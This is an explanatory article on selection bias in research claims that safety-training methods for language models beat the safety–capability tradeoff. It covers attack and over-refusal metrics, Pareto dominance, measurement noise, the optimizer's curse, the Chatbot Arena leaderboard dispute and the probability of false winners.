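# Selection bias in claims that a method beats the safety–capability tradeoff

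## What it means to beat the safety–capability tradeoff

The safety–capability tradeoff is the tendency of changes that make a language model safer to make it less capable or less helpful, and vice versa. For example, developers usually give a model extra training to decline harmful requests, but this tends to make it refuse some harmless ones too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the model learning a broad, cautious habit of refusing, which extends to harmless requests that share wording with harmful ones.

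Many papers report beating the tradeoff, typically with a scatter plot of safety against capability or helpfulness. Each point is a model, and the new method's point lies beyond all the others. The researchers have usually trained and scored many versions and published one. If they chose it using the same test data that produced its published score, that score will be too high on average. This is selection bias, the expected gap between a chosen model's score on the data used to choose it and its score on fresh data. How much the bias matters depends on what a paper claims, and the claims differ more than their wording suggests.

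### The two axes

The usual safety metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The requests are often jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has reworded or padded to get around the model's training. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers count as compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates support a comparison only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it well. For instance, a rate based on the best of several sampled answers is not comparable with one based on a single answer.

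The other axis shows either over-refusal or capability. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and again lower is better. It depends on the choice of prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which counts partial refusals as well as full ones, found consistently worse rates on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, than on prompts from Open Assistant. Capability benchmarks test skills such as general knowledge (MMLU) or mathematics (GSM8K, MATH500), so a model can keep its full MMLU score and still refuse most harmless prompts.

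*TRACE* (2026) trains models against attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and one of its settings is a penalty radius. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.2 cut the mean multi-turn attack success rate from 31.32% to 23.63% but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 12.15% to 47.52%. A single method therefore yields a curve of points, and whoever plots the results chooses which points to show.

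### Dominance and the frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. *The Safety Operator* (2026) applies a slightly stricter version to its own candidates, requiring that ASR fall and that ORR not rise. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates. Take five models with invented scores, where E is the new method and A is the model that the others started from:

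| Model | ASR (%) | ORR (%) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting model) | 40 | 5 | none |
| B | 25 | 12 | E |
| C | 27 | 20 | B, E |
| D | 10 | 30 | none |
| E (new method) | 15 | 10 | none |

With ASR on the horizontal axis and ORR on the vertical axis, the bottom-left corner is best. Adding E changes the frontier from A, B and D to A, E and D.

Four claims about E are easy to confuse:

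- **E dominates one baseline.** True: it beats B on both axes.
- **E dominates every baseline.** False, since A refuses fewer harmless requests and D resists more attacks.
- **E extends the frontier.** True, because no earlier model dominates it and it reaches a combination that none of them offered.
- **E improves safety at no cost.** False. Compared with A, it refuses twice as many harmless requests.

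Extending the frontier is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero and would also be on the frontier, unless a more helpful model reached zero too. A claim that a method loses no capability is hard to support because a benchmark can miss a loss by being noisy or by measuring the wrong thing. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a weaker version of this claim, reporting "only marginal utility degradation" for a method with an average ASR of 6.66%.

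Of the claims a paper can make about rival methods, beating every baseline is the most demanding, and it often rests on averages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report that their method Beacon has the lowest average safety error and the highest average reasoning accuracy on all four models in their main comparison. The safety average combines the over-refusal rate with three rates of harmful response. Beacon does not lead on every benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, SafeKey refuses fewer safe prompts (0.80% against 1.20%), and ThinkSafe scores higher on the AIME24 mathematics problems (73.33% against 72.47%). Chen and colleagues also had GPT-6 and human annotators grade the Qwen3-8B comparison, and Beacon still came first, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one judge.

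### Two claims and their support

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own reasoning about written safety rules, filter out the failures and repeat. They describe the result as a "superior balance" between safety and over-refusal, reached "without significantly compromising" general capabilities. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, the share of jailbreak responses that a judge rated harmless rose from 21.88% to 93.56%. Over-refusal fell from 12.86% to 11.63%, and the mean score on four capability benchmarks fell from 91.04 to 90.55.

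STAR-S dominates the starting model on safety and over-refusal, and no plausible selection effect produces a 72-point gain. The comparison with other methods is closer, with STAR-S dominating four of its six rivals. SafeChain refuses fewer harmless prompts (7.27%) but has much weaker safety (58.07%). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning scores 81.11% on safety, and its over-refusal rate is 0.03 points lower than that of STAR-S. "Superior balance" therefore means that STAR-S extends the frontier. Wu and colleagues report no statistical test of the half-point drop in capability, so "significantly" has only its everyday meaning.

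*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) claims "a Pareto-optimal balance between safety and utility". The method targets one weakness, which is that models tend to answer harmful questions phrased in the past tense. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 8% and left MMLU at 68.2. However, over-refusal on a set of difficult but harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%.

The claim is correct on those two rates, but it separates almost nothing. On ASR and ORR alone, nine of the ten Llama models in their main table, the untouched one included, lie on the frontier. Park and colleagues draw their own frontier on other axes. They plot the reduction in ASR against an "R-Score", which averages three terms:

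$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{T - T_0}{100 - T_0} + 1 - \frac{H - H_0}{100 - H_0} + 1 - \frac{|M - M_0|}{M_0}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the score for handling toxic prompts safely, $H$ is the over-refusal rate and $M$ is the MMLU score, with a zero marking the starting model. The utility axis therefore includes a safety term. For ASGuard on Llama, the terms are about 0.69, 0.47 and 1.00, which give an R-Score of 71.8. The untouched model's terms would be 0, 1 and 1, which give 66.7. ASGuard scores higher on this axis even though it refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts, because its gain on toxic prompts outweighs that loss.

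### From training run to table

Suppose a laboratory tries a new safety method on an open model. The team starts several runs with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the weight on a safety penalty. It looks at the scores and keeps one run. Each run has also saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals, and the team keeps one of those. If the method averages several models or steers a model's internal activations, the team has another number to choose. A candidate is any version that the team scored and could have reported.

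After training, the team also chooses benchmarks, a judge and a way of averaging, often after seeing early results. It decides how much to tune the baselines. An untuned baseline makes any new method look better, even if the new method's own score is accurate. Finally, the team picks the comparison for the main table.

Published papers show some of these decisions. Chen and colleagues compared four values for the share of training samples that Beacon keeps and chose 0.75 "based on ablation studies", which scored the values on safety error and reasoning accuracy, the two quantities in their headline claim. Wu and colleagues trained three rounds and reported the second. Safety rose with each round, so they did not simply pick the safest model, but they give no rule for stopping at the second. Park and colleagues list different learning rates and training lengths for different models but don't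 say which data they used to choose them. This kind of tuning is normal and mostly unavoidable, but it becomes a problem when researchers use the same data to make a choice and then to evaluate it.

The standard remedy is to divide the data by purpose. Researchers fit the model's parameters on a training set, choose among candidates on a selection set (called a "validation set" in many papers), and use a report set (or "test set") only to score what they have already chosen. Textbooks forbid tuning on the report set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives the theoretical reason: a hyperparameter is the same kind of thing as a parameter set by training, so tuning on test data is a form of training on them.

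*PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, kept checkpoint selection separate from evaluation. It saved a checkpoint at every training step, chose the one with the highest accuracy on a newly generated set of questions, and only then tested it on four published benchmarks that shared no items with that set.

Keeping selection data separate from evaluation data is harder when a benchmark is small and no similar one exists. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the obvious prompts to use for selection were the same 100 used for the final evaluation. The researchers randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other, and then reported the checkpoint chosen most often. The scores on the halves not used for selection matched the published ones, so this check found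 no sign that reusing the prompts had inflated the results.

When a claim involves two metrics, the selection set has to measure both. In one experiment, *The Safety Operator* found no candidate that lowered ASR without raising ORR on the evaluation split. It then rescored the ten nearest misses, whose ORR had risen by at most 1.5 points, on held-out data. All ten still lowered ASR but raised ORR by 1.05 to 1.89 points, and the paper reported a modest tradeoff.

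### A study that picks no winner

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is a useful contrast because it reports a whole grid of training configurations. It tests agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems or medical records. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools, and a grader model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Safety here seldom means refusal. For example, if an agent is asked to raise a patient's dose but isn't given a figure, a safe agent looks for the missing information or asks for it, while an unsafe one guesses.

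Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse outputs. The five training recipes favoured safety alone, helpfulness alone, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, or both at once. Plaut also tried two strengths of regularisation (which limits how far training moves the model), two sizes of trainable add-on, two graders and three random seeds, for a total of 480 combinations. Half the tasks were used for training and half for testing, and the grader that supplied a model's training preferences never graded that model's test results.

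Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. Across the configurations in the main analysis, a linear fit between the changes in the two explained 77% of the variance (R² = 0.77). With the larger add-on, it explained 75%. Training on both goals at once produced another point on the same line, and Plaut observed no "clear Pareto improvements".

This is decent evidence that reordering and re-weighting DPO mostly moves a model along the tradeoff, at least on this benchmark, but not that other methods must do the same. GPT-5.1, one of the models whose attempts went into the training data, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety with one grader, well off the line. The two datasets for training on both goals were also much smaller than the rest, with 2,093 and 3,580 pairs rather than more than 10,000, and Plaut notes that methods designed for several objectives may do better. *Toward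 Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) also found a clear tradeoff across base models. GPT-5.4, the most resistant to attack, refused 45.0% of legitimate requests in Chinese. But a configuration called META-SEA completed 87.5% of these legitimate requests, most after verifying the request. STAR-S and ASGuard use different training and a different notion of safety, so Plaut's line isn't evidence for or against them.

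The word "clear" matters in Plaut's finding, because the full tables contain models that dominate their starting point. Mistral NeMo, trained for helpfulness under the stronger regularisation, gained on both axes with one grader (helpfulness from 2.29 to 2.40, safety from 1.54 to 1.80). With the other grader, it gained on helpfulness and tied on safety. Phi 4, trained for helpfulness and then safety, rose from 2.20 to 2.30 on helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 on safety when graded by GPT-5 mini. When Plaut swapped the graders' roles, safety rose again but helpfulness fell from 2.67 to 1.81. A paper that reported only the GPT-5 mini result could have shown Phi 4 improving on both axes.

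## Measurement noise and the inflated score of the winner

Phi 4's apparent gain on both axes disappeared when Plaut swapped two graders. Every benchmark score depends on details of this kind, so it is best read as an estimate:

$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $X_k$ is the measured score of candidate $k$, $\mu_k$ is the true rate we would measure with unlimited fresh data, and $\varepsilon_k$ is an error that averages zero.

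Selecting the candidate with the best score inflates the reported result only when the scores contain measurement error. If a team measured 100 candidates exactly and published the best score, fresh data would confirm it. When the scores are noisy, the top candidate tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to fresh data. The amount of inflation therefore depends on how noisy the scores are. In safety evaluation, the noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts, the randomness of the model's answers, the grader, and the random seed used in training.

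### The sample of prompts

A benchmark holds a small sample of the requests that a model could receive. If a model complies with a share $p$ of harmful requests in general, and the benchmark has $n$ independent prompts, the typical size of the error in the measured ASR is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an ASR of 14% on 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or about 3.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from 7% to 21%. For an accuracy of 70% on 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, the standard error is only 0.4 points. The two axes of a safety–capability plot can therefore differ ninefold in precision. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many, and measuring that ASR as precisely as the accuracy would take about 8,000.

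If the model answers each prompt once, the formula already includes the randomness of its answers. But the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Jailbreaks built from one template tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true error larger than the formula's estimate.

### Random answers and inconsistent graders

Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely words. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

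Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. At the highest temperature alone, 13% to 24% did. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to small variations in GPU arithmetic and partly to the judge. Many changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When he counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

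Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. Flips on individual prompts don't by themselves show this, because they largely cancel in the total. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin tosses between refusal and compliance. The ASR would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On a benchmark of 100 prompts, the standard deviation would be 2.5 points, which is enough to reorder close candidates.

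Larsen also had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. The Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of answers and the Claude judge in 8.3%. A consistent difference in strictness shifts all candidates' scores in the same direction, so it distorts the published rate more than the choice of winner, unless some candidates hedge more than others. Random inconsistency in a judge's labels is a bigger problem for selection. When Larsen compared the Claude judge's labels for word-for-word identical answers, 0.4% of pairs disagreed for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

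Researchers have to repeat the whole evaluation to measure how much a safety score varies between runs, as Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) did in *From Detection to Refusal*. Their method strengthens refusals by scaling up the weights of a few internal components, with no further training. They tested six models before and after the edit, using 100 prompts from an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request. Across five generation seeds, the share of safe answers from the unedited models had standard deviations of 1.8 to 4.8 points. All six values are below what the formula above gives for 100 prompts, as expected, because the formula also includes variation from the choice of prompts.

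The edit raised the mean safety rate by 19 to 64 points, depending on the model, which is more than a seed effect of this size could produce. The same paper's comparison with a rival method, SmoothLLM, is less certain. On three models, Chu and colleagues report the highest average safety rate for their method, at 98% against 97% for SmoothLLM, but the gap before rounding is 0.7 points and each average has a standard error of about 0.9.

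Baselines are noisy too. The unedited LLaMA3 scores 72%, 75%, 77%, 81% and 84% under this type of attack in different tables of the paper. Chu and colleagues attribute such small discrepancies to the random seed. Seed variation accounts for most of the spread, but 72% is almost three standard deviations below the five-seed mean of 80.2%, so something else in the set-up probably changed. A new method's measured gain is 12 points larger against the 72% baseline than against the 84% one.

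### The training seed

Training also involves chance, since the seed determines, for example, the order in which a model sees its examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much safety scores vary when nothing of substance changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They scored each checkpoint by the share of requests it fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories.

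Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the effect depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes on Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. This 9-point difference reflects randomness in both training and generation. It is large compared with the standard error, which is about 2 points at this level for 440 prompts. But it is also the largest difference that Fraser and colleagues found among many combinations, so it does not show how much results typically vary.

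Smaller effects were easier to miss. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one run could have found the reverse. Fraser and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than one run each of five models.

Unlike the other sources of noise, the training seed can affect how safe a model is. Easy prompts, lucky sampling or a lenient grader can raise a model's score without making it any safer. A model that scores well because of its training seed may really be safer, in which case it will keep its lead on new prompts. But the next team to use the same method will draw a different seed, so the score from the best of five runs can be accurate for the released model and still overstate how well the method works.

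### Why the best score is too high

If two candidates have the same true safety rate, and each measurement is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, then each score is correct on average. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one score is too high, so the better score is 2 points too high. In the fourth, both scores are 2 points too low. The better score is therefore 1 point too high on average.

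The same holds for any number of candidates, equal or not:

$$E\left[\max_k X_k\right] \;\ge\; \max_k \mu_k \;\ge\; E\left[\mu_{\text{chosen}}\right]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest measured score is at least the measured score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true score. The right-hand inequality holds because the chosen candidate cannot truly be better than the best one. The winner's score is therefore biased upward even if each measurement is unbiased, the benchmark has no flaws and nobody has engaged in misconduct.

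Decision analysts call the winner's inflated score the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Their simplest case has three options of equal value, each measured with an independent, normally distributed error. The winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

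The inflation grows with the number of candidates. The table gives the expected maximum, in points on the two benchmarks above, for equal candidates with independent normal errors.

| Number of equal candidates | Inflation in standard errors | ASR of 14% on 100 prompts | Accuracy of 70% on 14,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 points | 0.6 points |
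| 16 | 1.77 | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.7 points | 1.0 points |

For ASR, the error runs downwards. A grid of four learning rates and four penalty weights gives 16 candidates. If all of them have a true ASR of 14%, the team should expect its best one to score about 8%, which in a results table would look like a reduction of more than 40%. (The normal curve slightly overstates the effect for rates this low, most noticeably with 100 candidates.)

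The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The first ten contribute one and a half standard errors, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about one more, so keeping the search small doesn't prevent the problem. The table covers one metric at a time, while a claim to beat the tradeoff needs a candidate that is good or lucky on both safety and capability.

### What shrinks the bias

The inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins whatever the noise, and its error is as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. But the differences have to be large before the inflation becomes negligible. Smith and Winkler reported in 2006 that, with three options, it fell from 0.85 to 0.22 standard deviations once the true values were one standard deviation apart. They later corrected the 0.22 to 0.54 because of an error in their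 simulation. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the best option wins 73% of the time. The inflation is still 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. For an ASR on 100 prompts, if the candidates' true rates are 3.5 points (about one standard deviation) apart, the winner still looks almost 2 points too safe on average, even though the team usually picks the best candidate.

De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, explain where the bias comes from by following a test one item at a time. Let $u_k$ be candidate $k$'s running total so far and $Y_k$ the random part of its score on the next item. The selection premium is

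$$\varphi_K(u) = E\left[\max_k (u_k + Y_k)\right] - \max_k u_k$$

The premium is the expected gain from choosing the leader after the next item instead of before it. It is never negative. It is largest when all the candidates are tied, and zero when the leader is so far ahead that one item cannot change which candidate leads. For candidates of equal quality, the premiums from all the items add up to exactly the inflation in the winner's total score.

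Real differences between the candidates can only reduce this inflation, provided the noise stays the same. When the candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error always wins, and the winner's error cannot be larger than that.

Larger test sets also help. For equal candidates, de la Pena and colleagues show that the inflation in the total score grows with the square root of the number of items. The inflation in the average score, which papers report, is therefore inversely proportional to that square root, so using four times as many items halves it. For equal candidates, this result does not support their conclusion that the bias builds up mainly during the first $\sqrt{n}$ or so items. In a test of 10,000 items, the first 100 would produce only a tenth of the bias in the total score.

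Shared errors reduce the bias in a different way. When every candidate answers the same prompts, an unusually hard set raises all their attack success rates together and has no influence on which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates matters. If each pair of candidates has errors with correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; E\left[\max_k Z_k\right]$$

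where $\sigma$ is the standard error and the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables, whose expected maximum is the second column of the table. With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for 16 candidates drops by half, from 6.1 points to about 3.1 in the ASR example. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run often give nearly the same answers, so 16 of them may offer far less room for luck than 16 separate runs. A team that scores each candidate on its own random draw of prompts gives up this protection.

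Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from generation but not the error from the choice of prompts. Removing the selection bias entirely requires either a separate set of prompts for reporting the score or nested cross-validation, which rotates the same data through selection and reporting.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a public argument about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, centred on the distinction between luck and real differences. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into an Arena Score with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

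In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies tested many versions of a model in private and published the score of only one. They traced 27 private versions to Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, a provider that tested 27 versions took second place with the one it made public. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard they studied.

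To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several versions, with true scores scattered around 1200, and keeps the highest scorer. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the main text and appendix. Both figures include real differences between the versions as well as measurement noise.

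In an appendix, Singh and colleagues isolate the noise by assuming that all the versions are identical. With 3,000 votes per version, an Arena Score has a standard error of 6.34 points, and they calculate that the best of 50 identical versions would gain 17.7 points. Their formula, $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ standard errors for $K$ versions, gives an upper limit on the expected gain. The exact expected gain for 50 versions is 2.25 standard errors, or 14.3 points.

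LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The two sides therefore differ little on the gain from noise alone, but they disagree about the rest of the simulated gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's operators, objects that the simulation conflates finding a better model with finite-sample error, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

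Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result even when the models are identical. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, a company that entered two identical copies and kept the better score would gain about 6 points on average. A second pair, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. With only one score for each version, we cannot tell how much of that gap is real.

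The operators have the stronger argument about the simulation. A real advantage persists when new votes are collected, so most of the 50 or 100 points would not be selection bias. Singh and colleagues are right that the companies did not have equal numbers of attempts, which is a separate problem. Comparing the best of 27 versions from one developer with a single entry from another is weak evidence of whose models are typically better. The same problem arises when a paper compares the best of many runs of its own method with one run of a baseline.

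As a partial remedy, LMArena also announced that if a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel before a release, the site will mark the published score as "provisional" until the model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. Chatbot Arena can collect fresh votes because visitors keep supplying new prompts, but a paper's test set is fixed. If researchers also used that test set to pick the winner, the inflation goes uncorrected until someone runs the model on other data.

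## How choosing on two metrics creates apparent dominance

A claim of dominance requires two good scores, one for safety and one for capability or helpfulness. When researchers test a single candidate, this requirement protects against luck, because a model that is no better than the baseline would have to be lucky twice. Most of that protection disappears when they pick the best of a dozen or more candidates.

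In the simplest case, a team compares K candidates with a baseline, and every candidate is truly equal to the baseline on both axes. The errors in the scores are independent, their spread on a given axis is the same for every model, and no two scores tie. Any candidate that appears to dominate the baseline is then a false winner.

### The chance of a false winner

One candidate has an even chance of beating the baseline on measured safety and, independently, an even chance of beating it on measured helpfulness. It therefore appears to dominate the baseline with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

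With several candidates, we can't simply multiply, because they all face the same baseline score. If the baseline was unlucky, it is an easy target for every one of them. Ranks get round this. Line up all K + 1 models by measured safety, best first. Since the models are equally good, the baseline is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 places. If it lands in place j, only the j − 1 candidates ahead of it can dominate it. It escapes them all if its helpfulness score is the best of these j models, which has probability 1/j. Averaging over the places gives

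$$P(\text{no false winner}) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}\frac{1}{j} = \frac{H(K+1)}{K+1}$$

where $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. The chance of at least one false winner is therefore

$$1 - \frac{H(K+1)}{K+1}$$

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the general formula for any number of axes, and this is its two-axis case. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the result is the same for every continuous error distribution, even if one axis is much noisier than the other. The table compares the results of the same search on one, two and three axes.

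| Number of equal candidates | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 73% | 51% |
| 16 | 94% | 80% | 61% |
| 50 | 98% | 91% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 86% |

With 16 candidates, a team that looks only at safety will find a false winner 94% of the time. Requiring a gain on helpfulness as well lowers this only to 80%. Each candidate has a one-in-four chance of appearing better on both metrics, so the team can expect four false winners on average.

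Adding axes makes false dominance less common, but searching over more models undoes the benefit. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) studies how many of $n$ random points no other point dominates. With a fixed number of axes $d$, the expected number grows only as fast as $(\log n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$. On two axes, 17 equal models have a measured frontier of 3.4 models on average, and each of the others appears to be dominated by a model that is no better. Because the frontier grows more slowly than the number of models, a large enough search will almost always produce a model that falsely appears to dominate another, whatever the fixed number of axes.

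Measuring the baseline more precisely makes a false winner more likely, although it also makes the apparent gains smaller. A noisy baseline sometimes scores well by chance, and then few candidates can beat it. More precise measurement reduces this effect. If the team knows the baseline's true rates exactly, each candidate's comparison with it is independent of the others, and the probability of at least one false winner is $1 - (3/4)^K$, which is 94% for 10 candidates and 99% for 16.

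Real scores can tie because a benchmark of 100 prompts gives only whole percentages. Two equal models with a true ASR of 14% will tie about 8% of the time, and two with a true ORR of 19% about 7% of the time. Dominance allows a tie on one axis, so ties raise one candidate's chance of appearing dominant from 25% to 28%. If the rule requires an improvement on both axes, ties lower that chance from 25% to 21%.

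### When luck on one axis hurts the other

The calculation so far assumes that a candidate's luck on safety has no connection with its luck on helpfulness. Suppose instead that its two errors are normally distributed with correlation r, where a positive error on either axis flatters the candidate. If the baseline's true rates are known exactly, the chance that one equal candidate appears to dominate is

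$$P = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}$$

This is Sheppard's formula, a classical result that *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses as a standard tool. Geometrically, many pairs of independent errors, plotted in standard units, form a circular cloud. The share of points in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. Points that are lucky on both axes fill a quarter turn, so their share is 1/4. Correlation stretches the cloud along a diagonal. Undoing the stretch to make the cloud circular again changes the wedge's angle from π/2 to π/2 + arcsin(r).

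| Correlation r | One candidate | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 7% | 70% |
| −0.5 | 17% | 95% |
| 0 | 25% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 99.8% |

The last column is calculated as if the 16 candidates were independent of each other. A search of this size usually turns up a false winner, even when good luck on one metric nearly always means bad luck on the other.

There is good reason to expect a negative r, because a training run that happens to leave a model more cautious will make it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it gains on safety and loses on helpfulness. Safety training can produce a large shift of this kind. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial prompts cut its ASR on one benchmark from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble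 jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. In the opposite direction, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that further training could reduce over-refusal while increasing compliance with harmful requests.

Comparisons of published models give mixed evidence on how strongly safety and helpfulness are linked. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, which is equivalent to −0.89 between safety and helpfulness. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models.

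*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) suggests how to reconcile these results. The rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was −0.10 across 72 models, but −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Models from different developers probably differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Being better at this improves both scores, which can hide the effect of caution. Candidates from one search are more like models from one family than models from different developers, so the within-family correlations are the better guide, though each is based on only seven models.

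These correlations include real differences between models, whereas r describes only the errors. If the two axes use unrelated prompts, the errors from the choice of prompts are independent and pull r towards zero. The training seed is the most likely source of a shared error. A seed that makes the model more cautious changes the model itself, so its effect counts as error only when the claim is about the method. In *Safety for Whom?*, changing the seed moved over-refusal on XSTest by as much as 8.0 points and harmful compliance by as much as 2.3. If seeds shifted caution as much as the choice of prompts shifts the scores, r would be −0.5.

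### How two selection rules inflate the scores

A team with several apparent winners still has to choose one to publish. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed how researchers tuning models for several objectives chose a final model. Some combined the metrics into one number, some used a single metric and others used handcrafted rules.

The first is to divide each candidate's gain on each axis by that axis's standard error, add the two results and keep the candidate with the highest total. Let $E_K$ be the expected maximum of K independent standard normal errors, which is 1.77 for 16 candidates. The sum of two independent standard normal errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of K sums averages √2 × $E_K$. Neither axis has an advantage, so each contributes half of this on average:

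$$\text{inflation on each axis} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,E_K}{2} = \frac{E_K}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With 16 candidates, the rule makes the winner look 1.25 standard errors better on each axis than it really is. Suppose every model has a true ASR of 14% and a true ORR of 19%, and each axis uses 100 prompts. The standard errors are then 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the winner looks 4.3 points better on ASR and 4.9 points better on ORR. The team should expect to report an ASR of about 9.7% and an ORR of about 14.1%, both more than a quarter below the true rates, for a model that is no better than the one it started with.

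The winner under this rule usually appears to dominate the baseline, even though the rule doesn't require it. Against an exactly known baseline, the winner of 16 appears better on both axes 88% of the time. A negative correlation r shrinks the inflation, multiplying it by √(1 + r). At r = −0.5, the winner still looks 3.1 points better on ASR and 3.5 points better on ORR.

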